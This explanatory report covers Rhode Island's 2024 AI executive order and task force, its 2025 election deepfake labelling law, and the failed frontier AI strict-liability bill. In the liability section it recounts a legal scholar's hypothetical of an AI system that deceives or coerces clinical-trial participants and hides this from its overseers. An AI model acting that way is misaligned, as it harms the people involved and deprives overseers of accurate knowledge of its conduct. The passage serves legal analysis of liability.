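# Rhode Island's AI task force, election deepfake law and frontier AI liability bill

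## The 2024 executive order and the AI task force

Since 2024 Rhode Island has tried three ways of governing artificial intelligence (AI). On 29 February 2024 Governor Dan McKee created an AI task force by executive order, which lets a governor organise the state's executive branch without a vote of the legislature. The order took effect the same day. Legislation on synthetic media in election campaigns (digitally manipulated images, recordings and videos that give a false but realistic impression) failed in 2024 and became law in July 2025. A third measure would have made the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, liable for some of the harm their systems cause, regardless of how much care they took. That bill died in committee in 2025 and again, in rewritten form, in 2026.

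The election and liability measures had to go through the General Assembly, the state's two-chamber legislature, which sits from January until about the end of June. Sponsors often file companion bills, which have matching texts in the House and Senate but separate numbers. A committee gives each bill a public hearing and then commonly votes to hold it for further study, which sets it aside. The committee can revive the bill later in the session, but many bills go no further. A revived bill may return as a Substitute A (Sub A), a rewritten version that replaces the original text and adds an A to the bill number, as in H 5872A. Both chambers must pass a bill before it reaches the governor. Bills they have not passed by the end of the session die, and a sponsor who wants to try again files a new bill the next year.

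Two AI proposals failed in the Rhode Island legislature in 2024. Representative Jacquelyn Baginski, a Cranston Democrat, filed a bill to let people sue over "algorithmic discrimination", such as biased automated decisions about employment. The House Committee on Innovation, Internet, & Technology held the bill for further study and it did not advance, according to The 74's *New Task Force to Create Road Map for AI Usage* (2024). Baginski and Senator Lou DiPalma, a Middletown Democrat, also filed companion bills on synthetic media in elections. The House passed Baginski's version, but it died in the Senate.

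In 2025 the Senate created a Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies. Victoria Gu, a Westerly Democrat, chairs it, and DiPalma, an engineer at the defence company Raytheon, is a member. It is a standing committee and, unlike the governor's task force, can send bills to the Senate floor.

### What the order requires

The House raised the state's own use of AI before McKee did. In 2023 it passed a resolution asking the Department of Administration for recommendations, including on where state offices "ought to use or not use automated decision systems". The governor's directive, which the Rhode Island Governor's Office published as *Executive Order 24-06 Artificial Intelligence and Data Centers of Excellence*, assigns duties to named officials in seven clauses. Much of it concerns data because, according to its preamble, the state needs well-governed, secure and standardised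 data before it can adopt AI efficiently and without bias.

Clause 1 directs the Department of Administration, the health agency's Data Ecosystem and the Rhode Island Longitudinal Data System, which holds education records, to create a single data governance structure. They must also build a federated data platform, which links the agencies' separate databases without merging them. Each agency keeps ownership of its data and must approve any sharing. Clause 2 treats state data researchers as agents of the programmes they study, as far as existing agreements allow. This is probably meant to ease their access to student and health records, since federal privacy law restricts disclosure to outsiders.

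Clause 3 requires the Department of Administration to create the post of chief data officer in its technology division, Enterprise Technology Strategy and Services (ETSS). The officer runs a Data Center of Excellence, a small expert unit that develops "strategies and recommendations" on data quality, data sharing and readiness for AI. Under clause 4, the same officer sets up an AI Center of Excellence. This centre must write a state code of ethics for AI that minimises bias and guides employees, develop a risk analysis and safeguards, and consult the Institute for Cybersecurity & Emerging Technologies at Rhode Island College. Brian Tardiff, the state's chief digital officer, called the code "our first order of business" in the Rhode Island Governor's Office's *Governor McKee Signs Executive Order Establishing Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2024).

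Clause 5 requires every state agency to share data as far as is practical and lawful. An agency that cannot share data because of a law or contract must notify the chief data officer in writing, and one that can share only part of it must work out a procedure for doing so, such as redaction. The clause's only instruction on AI is that agencies identify opportunities to use it "securely and transparently". They have no duty to publish a list of the AI systems they already run, test those systems for discrimination, or stop using one that fails.

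Clause 6 establishes the task force to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and advise state policymakers. The governor appoints the members and can dismiss them at will. They must follow the Open Meetings Act, the state law that opens public bodies' meetings to the public. Clause 7 directs the labour department, the education department and the postsecondary commissioner's office to develop AI training for state workers, municipal employees and the private workforce.

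The order sets no deadlines or penalties, and it gives the task force no budget, no power to demand documents and no authority to make rules. Any force it has comes from the governor's position as head of the executive branch. A department director who ignores it answers to the governor, and a later governor can withdraw it alone. McKee could not have used the order to create a right to sue or to impose a fine on a private company. Baginski's discrimination bill needed the legislature because it would have created a right to sue.

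### The task force at work

McKee chose Jim Langevin, a former congressman, as chair, and Chris Parisi, who runs a Providence marketing firm, as vice chair. Langevin also heads the Rhode Island College institute that the AI Center of Excellence must consult. What's Up Newp (2024), a local news site, named 24 members, nine of whom ran state departments or offices. DiPalma and Baginski represented the legislature. A large share of the other members came from employers, including Citizens Bank, the submarine builder General Dynamics Electric Boat, the insurer Amica and the hospital group Care New England. Organised labour had one seat, as did a student from Bishop Hendricken, a high school. The list includes no civil-liberties organisation and no company that trains frontier models, which is consistent with the task force's main concern of how local employers and agencies should adopt AI.

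Tim Henry, who directs the AI degree at Rhode Island College, led an academic team of eight that worked alongside them. In *RIC Prof. Tim Henry Joins Former Congressman Langevin*, the college promised a state code of ethics and a full report "by next summer", meaning summer 2025.

The task force first met on 15 July 2024, four and a half months after the signing. The 74 described the meeting as a light introduction. McKee hoped the group's report would contribute to a plan to raise Rhode Islanders' incomes by 2030. The state was already advertising for a consultant to advise the task force. Amica's chief executive expected to use AI in "probably every part of our business" within five years. Christopher Horvath of Citizens Bank was concerned about criminals exploiting AI, and Tardiff said that deployments could not work without data security.

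In December 2024 the task force split into six fact-finding teams, covering government, education, health care, finance, small business, and manufacturing and defence. It sought public input statewide through an online survey about people's awareness and experience of AI, which was open for only two weeks, from 25 April to 9 May 2025. The Rhode Island Governor's Office's *Governor McKee, Rhode Island AI Task Force Invite Public Input* (2025) invited residents to describe how they wanted the state to use AI, if at all, and what worried them about it.

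### What came of it

The task force released its final report, a 75-page action plan, on 28 January 2026, about half a year later than its members had first planned. The University of Rhode Island's *Rhode Island’s AI Task Force Report* described the group as having "completed its work".

Education and jobs come first in the plan. The task force wants Rhode Island to be a national leader in applied AI by 2030, with AI-focused curricula in schools and colleges by the same year, Mudambi reported in *R.I. unveils strategy to create a statewide AI proficient workforce*. Langevin explained the priority in an interview for Ocean State Media's *How Rhode Island plans to harness the power of artificial intelligence*, saying that more than 70% of surveyed employers would rather hire someone with AI skills and no experience than someone with long experience and no AI skills. These are stated preferences,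 which are weaker evidence than hiring records.

The task force proposed a "centralized AI guidance body" in government and trials of AI in public services, perhaps chatbots for residents or tools for the state's bus system. It also proposed AI for Rhode Island, or AI-RI, a physical and virtual hub where businesses could try out AI tools on their own data. The plan, which Langevin called a blueprint, ends by recommending the appointment of "owners" for each theme, but Ocean State Media's *Rhode Island releases its roadmap for AI* (2026) pointed out that it doesn't name any.

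Regulation is a small part of the task force's work. ETSS listed recommendations for "regulations or frameworks" among the group's goals on its web page, *State of Rhode Island AI Task Force*. According to Mudambi, the plan includes a central regulatory framework for state agencies that hold a lot of data, such as those in health and human services, and a body to evaluate risks like job displacement, privacy and algorithmic bias. Henry told reporters that, for the wider economy, the group wanted an advisory panel from industry, universities and government, and was not looking for government to "lay out strict regulations".

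The plan also has the state creating a Center of Excellence for AI and data, which McKee had ordered almost two years before. *Enterprise Technology Strategy and Services Annual Report 2025* (Tardiff, 2026) says the state hired its chief data officer in 2024 and in March 2025 asked vendors to bid on creating the centre, the data governance programme and the integrated data system. At the end of January 2026 officials were still evaluating the bids. The report's target for an award was the first quarter of 2026, but at the briefing on the action plan that same week Tardiff spoke of the end of spring. The report also listed AI policies and controls as work still to do. A working group was aiming for "governed AI deployment" by the end of March, and one active project was to give executive agencies Microsoft's Copilot chatbot.

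The state does not appear to have published a code of ethics as of late 2026, although an internal document may exist. ETSS issued or revised several security policies that summer, on matters such as access control and supply chains. In September it added a guideline on classifying data, partly to improve "AI opportunities", but the state labels the guideline as advice that "is not policy". The Rhode Island Department of Education's AI guidance for schools carries a similar disclaimer. Training has moved faster, at least in the universities. The University of Rhode Island's *URI professors aiding state’s push to become national leader in artificial intelligence* (2026) announced a computer science track in AI, due to start later that year, and an undergraduate certificate in AI from its College of Engineering.

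The task force's recommendations are not binding, but the order's directives bind executive agencies and have led to a chief data officer and a tender.

### The bill to inventory state AI systems

Representative John Lombardi, a Providence Democrat, had been trying since before the order to put firmer duties on the agencies. In 2024 he introduced a bill to make the Department of Administration list every agency that uses AI, News From The States reported in *Rhode Island now has its own AI task force and data center*. He tried again in 2025 with H 5123, which died that June, and in January 2026 with H 7119, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2026).

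H 7119 set dates, which the executive order had not. By the end of 2027, and every year after that, the department would have had to publish an inventory of all AI systems in use by state agencies. The inventory would have listed each system's name, vendor and capabilities, whether it had made or materially supported a decision, and whether anyone had assessed its impact beforehand. From 1 February 2028, agencies would have had to assess any AI system for unlawful discrimination before introducing it. A permanent commission of 13 would have met at least six times a year to monitor the state's use of AI. Its members would have included the attorney general, the public defender and the chief justice, or their representatives, and four academic experts. The bill also covered the courts, which a governor's order cannot bind.

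The state does have an inventory of a kind, as an appendix to Tardiff's annual report. It names six applications with AI switched on:

| Office | Application | Type of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cannabis regulation | Seed-to-sale tracking system | Natural language processing |
| Legal services | CourtAlert | Natural language processing |
| Motor vehicles | Chatbot | Natural language processing |
| Motor vehicles | Credentialing system | Computer vision, machine learning |
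| Taxation | Customer contact centre | Natural language processing |
| Taxation | Taxpayer compliance and collections | Machine learning, generative AI |

The list is rough. Its detailed entries use the term "machine learning", but its summary table counts systems under "machine language", which the glossary defines as the binary code that a processor runs. A taxpayer can learn from the list that the state uses AI in collections, but not whether the software helps decide whom to pursue or whether anyone checked it for bias. H 7119 would have required answers to both questions.

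The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Rhode Island supported the bill on those grounds. In its *Testimony on 26-H 7119* (2026), the group argued that AI in government should face "stringent transparency and vetting requirements" because automated systems can perpetuate discriminatory patterns, and it singled out the provisions on discrimination as critical. It did not cite a case of harm from a Rhode Island system, and such a case would be hard to find without a fuller inventory.

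The bill also had weaknesses. It contained no penalty, and it let the head of the agency that wanted to use a system decide whether that system would discriminate. The Department of Administration would have compiled the inventory, written the rules and chaired the commission, while also housing the technology division that runs much of the state's software. The definition of AI covered any technique "designed to approximate a cognitive task", which could have required a lot of paperwork for ordinary office software.

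The House Innovation, Internet, & Technology Committee heard the bill on 8 April 2026 and held it for further study the same day (FastDemocracy, *HB 7119*, 2026). It never reached a floor vote. McKee signed other AI laws after that session, covering companion chatbots, AI in mental health treatment, and notice to patients when AI documents a medical visit (Castro, *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI*, 2026).

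## The election deepfake law of 2025

Rhode Island's election deepfake law requires political campaigns to label realistic fakes of real people in the 90 days before an election. A candidate who appears in an unlabelled fake can sue. Governor McKee signed the law on 2 July 2025, and it took effect that day. It is chapter 17-30 of the state's General Laws. Baginski and DiPalma sponsored it on behalf of Secretary of State Gregg Amore, whose office helps run elections.

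### What campaigns must label

The Rhode Island General Assembly's enacted law, *Deceptive and Fraudulent Synthetic Media in Election Communications* (2025), defines synthetic media as an image, audio recording or video of a person that someone has intentionally manipulated by digital means to make it "realistic but false". It must appear to a reasonable person to show a real individual, but depict something that did not happen. It must also create a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" from the unaltered original. The definition can cover ordinary photo editing as well as AI-generated media, but not false written statements.

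The comparison with an original works well for altered footage, but a video that AI generates from scratch has no original, so a defendant could argue that the law doesn't cover it. That argument would probably fail, because the law's required label covers images "generated by artificial intelligence".

The definition of a candidate is also awkward. The word "means and includes an incumbent or current office holder", which, read literally, could exclude challengers. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this, and the 2024 version of the bill used the clearer phrase "also includes". In practice, the definition protects officeholders who are not on the ballot.

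The ban applies to candidates, their authorised committees, political action committees (PACs), party committees, and anyone who makes an independent expenditure (roughly, money spent on election advocacy without coordinating with a candidate). Within 90 days of an election with a candidate on the ballot, they may not distribute synthetic media that they know or should know is deceptive. Rhode Island holds its state primaries in September and its general election in November, so the two periods overlap and together run from June to election day in November. Distributing an unlabelled fake in April does not violate this chapter unless a special election is within 90 days.

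The same material is lawful if it carries a label stating that AI has manipulated or generated the image. On an image or video, the label must be easy to read and at least as large as the largest other text. In a video, it must also stay on screen throughout. For audio alone, a speaker must read the disclosure clearly at the beginning and end, and at least every two minutes if the recording lasts longer than that.

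Four groups of exemptions limit the law further:

- Radio, television and cable companies, mobile apps and streaming services are exempt unless they distribute the material as a PAC or as an independent spender.
- News websites, newspapers and magazines may publish a fake if they clearly state that it does not accurately represent the candidate.
- Satire and parody need no label, but the law does not define either.
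- Interactive computer services, a term from federal law that covers social networks and other websites that carry users' posts, are exempt without conditions.

Rhode Island PBS's *After Winning Over House for Second Year, Fate of Election Deepfakes Bill* (2025) described the 2025 bill as extending disclosure requirements to ads on apps and streaming services. The requirements apply only to the campaigns that place the ads, which must label their videos wherever they run. The companies that own the apps and streaming services do not have to check for labels or remove unlabeled videos.

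### What a candidate can obtain

Only a candidate depicted in the synthetic media can sue under the law. The law creates no crime or fine and gives no enforcement role to the attorney general or the state Board of Elections. If a campaign fabricated a recording of an appointed election official giving the wrong polling hours, nobody could use this law to stop it.

The candidate can ask a court for an injunction against further distribution, general damages for harm such as a lost reputation, and special damages for specific financial losses. The candidate must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil test of more likely than not. The court may order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees, even if the loser is the candidate.

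Suppose a campaign makes a video in which its opponent appears to admit taking bribes, and runs it on television and social media 60 days before the vote. If the video has no label, the campaign has broken the law. The campaign can hardly deny knowing that the video was false, since it made it. The opponent can seek an injunction and damages, but has to go to court quickly because the law sets no deadline for a ruling. The injunction would apply to the campaign. The television station and the social network are exempt, and copies that supporters have already shared could stay online.

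If the campaign adds a proper label, the opponent has no claim under chapter 17-30, however damaging the video is. A label in small print or only at the end would not count, and the opponent could sue under the chapter as if the video had no label. The chapter leaves other claims open, including defamation. A politician who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and a label would help the campaign argue that it never presented the confession as fact.

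An anonymous private individual might make the same video and post it without a label. The law covers individuals only if they are candidates or make an independent expenditure. Someone who spends little or nothing has probably not made one, so the opponent probably has no claim under the chapter. Paying to promote the video may count as an independent expenditure. If it does, the opponent could seek an injunction and damages, but would still have to identify the maker, probably by asking a court to order the platform to hand over account details.

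The damages provision has another gap. It allows damages against a campaign or group "that generated the synthetic media", but the ban covers distribution. A party committee that knowingly runs a fake made by an outsider could therefore face an injunction but might avoid damages.

### From the 2024 bill to the 2025 law

Baginski introduced the first version, H 7387, in January 2024. Amore attributed its death in the Senate Judiciary Committee to broadcasters and technology companies, which feared lawsuits over unlabelled ads on their services, according to Rhode Island PBS. The sponsors changed both whom the ban covered and how far it exempted those companies:

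| Version | Who must label | Broadcasters paid to run an ad | Online services |
|---|---|---|---|
| H 7387 (January 2024) | Any person or organisation | Exempt after a good-faith effort to check that it is not synthetic | No general exemption |
| H 7387A (2024) | The "creator" of the fake | Same as above | Interactive computer services exempt |
| H 5872 (February 2025) | Candidates, committees and independent spenders | Exempt if they do not actually know it is synthetic | Interactive computer services exempt |
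| H 5872A (enacted) | Same as above | Exempt unless acting as a PAC or independent spender | Apps and streaming services also exempt, on the same terms as broadcasters |

The original H 7387, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Deceptive and Fraudulent Synthetic Media in Election Communications* (2024), could have made a television station liable for distributing a fake. Substitute A reduced that risk by applying the ban only to creators. But it still tied the exemption for paid ads to a good-faith check, and a station's lawyers could reasonably worry about what would happen if the station had not made one. The first 2025 text replaced the check with a test of actual knowledge, and the final version dropped that test too.

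The change from covering creators to covering campaigns also excluded most private individuals from the bill. Under H 7387A, the anonymous maker in the example above would have been liable as a creator, even without spending any money.

The House State Government & Elections Committee held H 5872 for further study on 18 March 2025, then approved the substitute on 3 April. The House passed it on 8 May by 64 votes to 1, according to Rhode Island PBS. Representative Jennifer Stewart, a Pawtucket Democrat, cast the only vote against it. Representative Arthur Corvese, who had co-sponsored the 2024 bill, abstained. His son-in-law was a policy director at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

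At that point DiPalma's companion bill, S 816, was still in the committee where the 2024 bill had died, and Senate President Valarie Lawson had not committed to it. DiPalma argued that the state should act before a deepfake disrupted a local race: "Once something happens in a local election, watch how fast this passes." John Marion, director of the good-government group Common Cause Rhode Island, made a similar argument. In 2012 the legislature had required interest groups to disclose their election spending, so the state was ready when large sums from undisclosed donors arrived in 2014.

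The Senate committee approved both bills on 18 June. S 816A cleared both chambers on 20 June, according to Open States' *SB 816* (2025), and the Senate passed H 5872A the next day, according to Open States' *HB 5872* (2025). They became chapters 409 and 410 of the 2025 public laws. Amore listed the legislation among his department's priorities in the Rhode Island Department of State's *Secretary of State Gregg M. Amore Statement on End of Legislative Session* (2025). The wider exemptions are a more likely reason for the Senate's change of mind than his support alone, since the 2024 bill had also come from his office, but nobody in the Senate appears to have said so publicly.

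### The ACLU's objection

The ACLU of Rhode Island opposed the bill throughout. Its *Testimony on 25-S 816* (2025) argued that the First Amendment protects speech most strongly in political campaigns and covers even some false statements about public officials. The group also objected that the bill treated all synthetic media as deceptive. The text supports this reading, because it bans "deceptive and fraudulent synthetic media, as defined in subsection (b)", but subsection (b) defines only synthetic media, with no separate test for deception or fraud.

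The ACLU gave two examples of speech that the law might cover. The first was an ad that strings together remarks a politician made at different times. Campaigns have made such ads for years, but a politician could now claim that an AI-assisted one left a "fundamentally different impression". This is a serious problem, though a court might answer that the politician did make each remark. The second was a genuine speech placed against an AI-generated background of Hell, without satirical intent. That example is weaker because few viewers would find the setting realistic, and a fabricated empty hall would have been a better one.

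On 27 June, the day both bills reached McKee, the group asked him to veto them. Its *Request to Veto 25-H 5872A and 25-S 816A* (2025) added that the detailed rules for the label could "significantly and inappropriately impact the political message". It also warned that courts particularly disfavour injunctions against speech because such orders amount to censorship.

Amore had already defended the bill in May, after the ACLU first raised its concerns. "We're not designing a felony here," he told the Rhode Island Current, a news site. He said the aim was to give voters accurate information in the last 90 days before an election. He was right that the penalties are mild and that a campaign can use any fake it labels. But the First Amendment also limits civil lawsuits and mandatory labels, so his answer did not settle the constitutional question.

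### Rulings on other states' laws

When the ACLU wrote to McKee, it could cite one preliminary ruling against a similar law in California. Federal judges have since struck down that law and one in Hawaii. Neither decision binds Rhode Island courts, but a challenger there would rely on both.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled against AB 2839, a California law restricting materially deceptive election content. Christopher Kohls, who had made an AI parody of Kamala Harris, challenged the law along with the satirical site the Babylon Bee and another commentator. Mendez found that it singled out speech by topic, viewpoint and speaker, so it had to survive strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. He accepted that California had a compelling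 interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but held that it had not shown why narrower laws, fact-checking or counter-speech would fail. His injunction protects only the people and companies that sued.

Rhode Island's law avoids several of the faults that Mendez found in California's AB 2839. The California law let any recipient of a fake sue, and Mendez suggested limiting lawsuits to candidates who had suffered harm. Rhode Island allows only the depicted candidate to sue, although it does not require proof of harm for an injunction. California penalised only content likely to damage a candidate or undermine confidence in an election, which Mendez found both biased and vague. Rhode Island's ban also covers flattering fakes, so a candidate who fabricates a cheering crowd around herself must label the image. Rhode Island exempts satirists, whom California required to add a disclaimer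 that Mendez said "would kill the joke".

The required label is a more serious weakness. California also tied the size of its label to the other text on screen, and Mendez found that the label would often fill the whole screen. Rhode Island's size rule could have the same effect in an ad with a large headline. Mendez also held that compulsory labels on political speech face strict scrutiny even when they are accurate.

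Rhode Island could respond that its label resembles the "paid for by" notices that campaign ads already carry, which courts review less strictly. Mendez rejected that comparison partly because the California plaintiffs were humorists. The comparison should be more persuasive for a law that covers campaigns and exempts satire, but he added that strict scrutiny would apply even in the campaign finance setting. If a court rejected only the size rule, Rhode Island could ask it to keep the rest, as the chapter provides. Mendez refused a similar request because what remained of California's label rule would have singled out satire, whereas Rhode Island would be left with a general duty on campaigns to label their deepfakes.

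The law also treats speakers differently. A campaign that posts an unlabelled fake can be sued, while a volunteer who posts the same file at no cost probably cannot. Apps and broadcasters are exempt. The changes that probably helped the bill pass the Senate therefore made it easier to challenge in court. The state's best defence is that campaigns have the strongest motive to deceive voters, but a judge could ask why an equally convincing fake from someone else needs no label.

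The Hawaii ruling increases this risk. Judge Shanlyn Park sided with the Babylon Bee and a local resident in the US District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Hawaii's law was harsher than Rhode Island's because it carried criminal penalties, let groups representing voters sue and had no exemption for satire. But it also exempted most broadcasters and required a label as large as the largest text. According to The Washington Times (2026), Park found that the law discriminated by content and speaker, which made it "presumptively invalid".

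Minnesota's law is still in force, but the courts have not decided whether it is constitutional. The law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake without the depicted person's consent in order to influence an election, and it has no express defence for labelled deepfakes. On 9 February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to block it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), the court found that one plaintiff, Kohls, could not sue because his videos, which he labels as parody, were not deepfakes under the law. It found that another, the state legislator Mary Franson, could sue but had waited 16 months without a good reason. The plaintiffs' lawyers report on the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) page that the appeals court later declined to rehear the case. A judge may now coordinate the case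 with a separate challenge by X Corp., which owns the social network X.

California has appealed in the *Kohls v. Bonta* litigation. The arguments described in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) concern AB 2655, a separate law that required large platforms to remove or label deceptive content. It is unclear whether the appeal also covers AB 2839. A decision on AB 2655 alone would matter little to Rhode Island, whose law exempts platforms.

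### The 2026 elections

The 2026 primary and general election were the first statewide contests under the law. There is no known complaint, lawsuit, official guidance or disputed ad involving the law from either election. This is weak evidence that campaigns complied, because no agency collects complaints under the law and a lawyer's letter could persuade a campaign to withdraw an ad without the public hearing of it.

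Rhode Island's approach is common. Curi and Deehan (2026), in *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind*, counted 29 states with election deepfake laws in effect, most of which require disclosure.

A dispute in New York shows how Rhode Island's reliance on candidates' lawsuits could matter. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, ran a video with AI-generated likenesses of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. It carried a small "paid for by" notice but did not mention AI. Goldin (2026) reported in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* that the state Democratic Party complained to New York's Board of Elections in August. Under Rhode Island's law, the party could not have sued. If the video ran within 90 days of the election, Hochul could have sued, and so could Mamdani as a current officeholder. Blakeman's campaign would probably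 have argued that the video was satire, and a judge would have had to decide without a definition of satire in the statute.

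## The 2025 liability bill and the theory behind it

Like the election law, Rhode Island's AI liability bill relied on private lawsuits and gave regulators no role. Representative Lauren Carson, a Newport Democrat, introduced it in the House on 29 January 2025 as H 5224, and Gu introduced the Senate companion, S 358, on 21 February. The bill drew on the work of Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, who wrote in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that he helped design it.

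### The gap in current law

Suppose an AI system injures a stranger even though its user gave it a harmless task and supervised it sensibly. The stranger probably cannot recover damages from the user, because the user did nothing wrong. The developer may not owe anything either, if it took the usual precautions. The loss then falls on the stranger, who had no say in how the system was built or used.

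This result follows from negligence, the ordinary rule for accidents, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff has to identify a precaution the defendant should have taken and show that it would have prevented the injury. Weil (2025), in *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224*, told the House Judiciary Committee that courts keep this inquiry narrow. When the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver should have bought a smaller car.

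Weil expected courts to treat AI companies the same way. Courts would ask whether a developer had skipped a well-established safety technique, but not whether it should have released the system at all, given how little anyone knows about controlling such systems. Leading researchers think making powerful future systems safe will take major technical breakthroughs. If they are right, a company could use every accepted technique, release a dangerous model and still not be negligent.

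Products liability, the law on defective goods, would not help much in Weil's view. It applies only to commercial sellers of products, which he thought would exclude AI that companies give away or provide as a service. Courts have not settled when software counts as a product, so that limit may be weaker than he suggested. His second argument concerns the three kinds of defect that the law recognises:

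- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a badly welded joint. The seller is liable however good its quality control was, but such defects are rare in software because copies are nearly always identical.
- A design defect exists if the seller could have made the product safer without giving up too much in price, performance or durability. This is close to asking whether the seller took reasonable care.
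- A warning defect is a failure to tell buyers about a danger, which courts also judge much as they judge negligence.

Strict liability makes a defendant liable for harm regardless of how much care it took. It makes the most difference to precautions that are not yet standard. Suppose a developer could build a new monitoring system for $1 million and prevent $3 million of expected harm to strangers. If no other company has such a system, a court applying negligence is unlikely to find the developer at fault for lacking one. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay the $3 million, so it saves money by building the system. It also has to count the likely harm when it decides whether to release a model.

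Courts have decided few cases of this kind, so any estimate of the gap's size depends on predicting how they would rule. A plaintiff who obtained internal tests showing that a company knew its model was dangerous would have a reasonable negligence claim. Weil's argument is strongest when a company tested a model properly and found nothing alarming, but the model hurt someone anyway.

### The wider proposal

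The bill contained only part of what Weil had proposed. Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate, because the responsible company would go bankrupt or the courts might no longer function. Weil put the largest current insurance policies at about $10 billion in a 2024 interview, Filan's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. A company that cannot pay more than it owns has too little reason to avoid a trillion-dollar disaster, even under strict liability.

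His solution was to charge for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. Courts would do this through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial, deceives or coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its overseers. The trial causes 100 participants $100,000 of harm each, so compensation comes to $10 million. If a jury also found that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk would be 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion, and each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

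Current law is an obstacle to such an award because courts grant punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. The award in this example is also 200 times the compensation, and Weil acknowledged that courts are reluctant to allow such high multiples. Another objection is that the calculation depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure well. Weil replied that regulators have to estimate the same risk when they decide how strict to be, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed.

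Weil also wanted legislatures to require more insurance coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company that could not find an affordable policy, or enough capital to insure itself, could not deploy the model. The requirement would bring in a cautious insurer when a developer underestimated the danger. It would also help if small accidents were too rare to make punitive damages a real threat, a weakness Weil admitted in his plan.

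The Rhode Island bill took up little of this:

| Weil's proposal | The 2025 bill |
|---|---|
| Strict liability for advanced AI | Included, but only for wrongful conduct that harms non-users |
| Punitive damages for uninsurable risk, without malice or recklessness | Left out |
| Compulsory liability insurance | Left out |
| A broad view of which harms are foreseeable enough to count | Left out |
| Changes to damages for loss of life | Left out |
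| A safety fund financed from punitive damages | Left out |
| Clear notice of liability before the first case | Included, through the statute itself |

H 5224 left out the parts he designed for catastrophes. It could have made a developer pay for a fraud or a fatal accident, but it added no extra liability for a disaster that would bankrupt the company. That may have made it easier to defend, because a legislator could support it without accepting any particular estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.

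Weil had also suggested that courts could treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, an existing category that carries strict liability. H 5224 instead contains a new rule. A later model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), uses the existing category and imposes strict liability for catastrophic harm "as an ultra-hazardous activity".

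### Which models and companies it covered

H 5224, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), would have added one short section to the state's General Laws and taken effect on passage. S 358 almost certainly had the same wording, though small differences are possible. The sponsors presented the two as a single measure in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025). The Rhode Island Senate Judiciary Committee's *Notice of Meeting* (2025) gives S 358 the same title and purpose as H 5224, and the bills' drafting numbers are consecutive. An automated summary of S 358, BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025), lists the same presumption and defences as H 5224.

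A covered model was one that took more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations and more than $100 million to train. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) produced another covered model if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The developer was whoever did the training that crossed these thresholds.

The definitions come almost word for word from SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols, hire auditors and be able to shut their models down. H 5224 took the definitions without those duties or California's provisions for updating the thresholds. The figures of 10^26 operations and $100 million imply a price of $1 for every 10^18 operations.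 If that price halved, a model would need twice as many operations to reach $100 million and be covered.

Carson said in the sponsors' press release that fully self-driving cars would be on Texas roads that year. The example was odd because the models driving those cars were probably too small for the bill to cover. The 2026 version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052*, removed the thresholds from the definition of a developer.

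The 2025 bill also covered derivatives of a covered model, including unmodified copies, copies with changes other than fine-tuning, and copies with a small amount of fine-tuning. A company that published its model for anyone to download could therefore be liable for what a copy did on someone else's computer. If another company fine-tuned the model heavily enough to create a new covered model, responsibility would apparently pass to that company.

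The bill left a gap between light and heavy fine-tuning. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 operations and cost no more than $1 million. It counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A copy whose fine-tuning cost $5 million was therefore neither. At the price implied by the main threshold, 3×10^25 operations cost $30 million, so the gap would have run from $1 million to $30 million.

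The error probably began with California's SB 1047, which defined a lightly fine-tuned derivative as one whose fine-tuning cost *exceeds* $10 million. That makes little sense for light fine-tuning. The Rhode Island drafters changed this to "does not exceed" but also lowered the figure to $1 million. If they had kept the $10 million figure, the bill would have covered the $5 million fine-tune.

Suppose a company spends that $5 million adapting a covered model to handle insurance claims, and the adapted model defrauds a stranger. The original developer could argue that this version is not a derivative, and the company that adapted it does not meet the definition of a developer. The stranger might reply that the adapted version is still a covered model because its total training exceeded 10^26 operations. A judge could accept that argument, but doing so would make the separate rules on fine-tuning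 nearly redundant.

Another drafting error affects AI agents, which typically combine a model with other software. The bill was meant to count such combinations as derivatives, but it numbers them as if they were a separate definition. A court would probably correct this, since California's bill has the same item, with the same number, in its list of derivatives.

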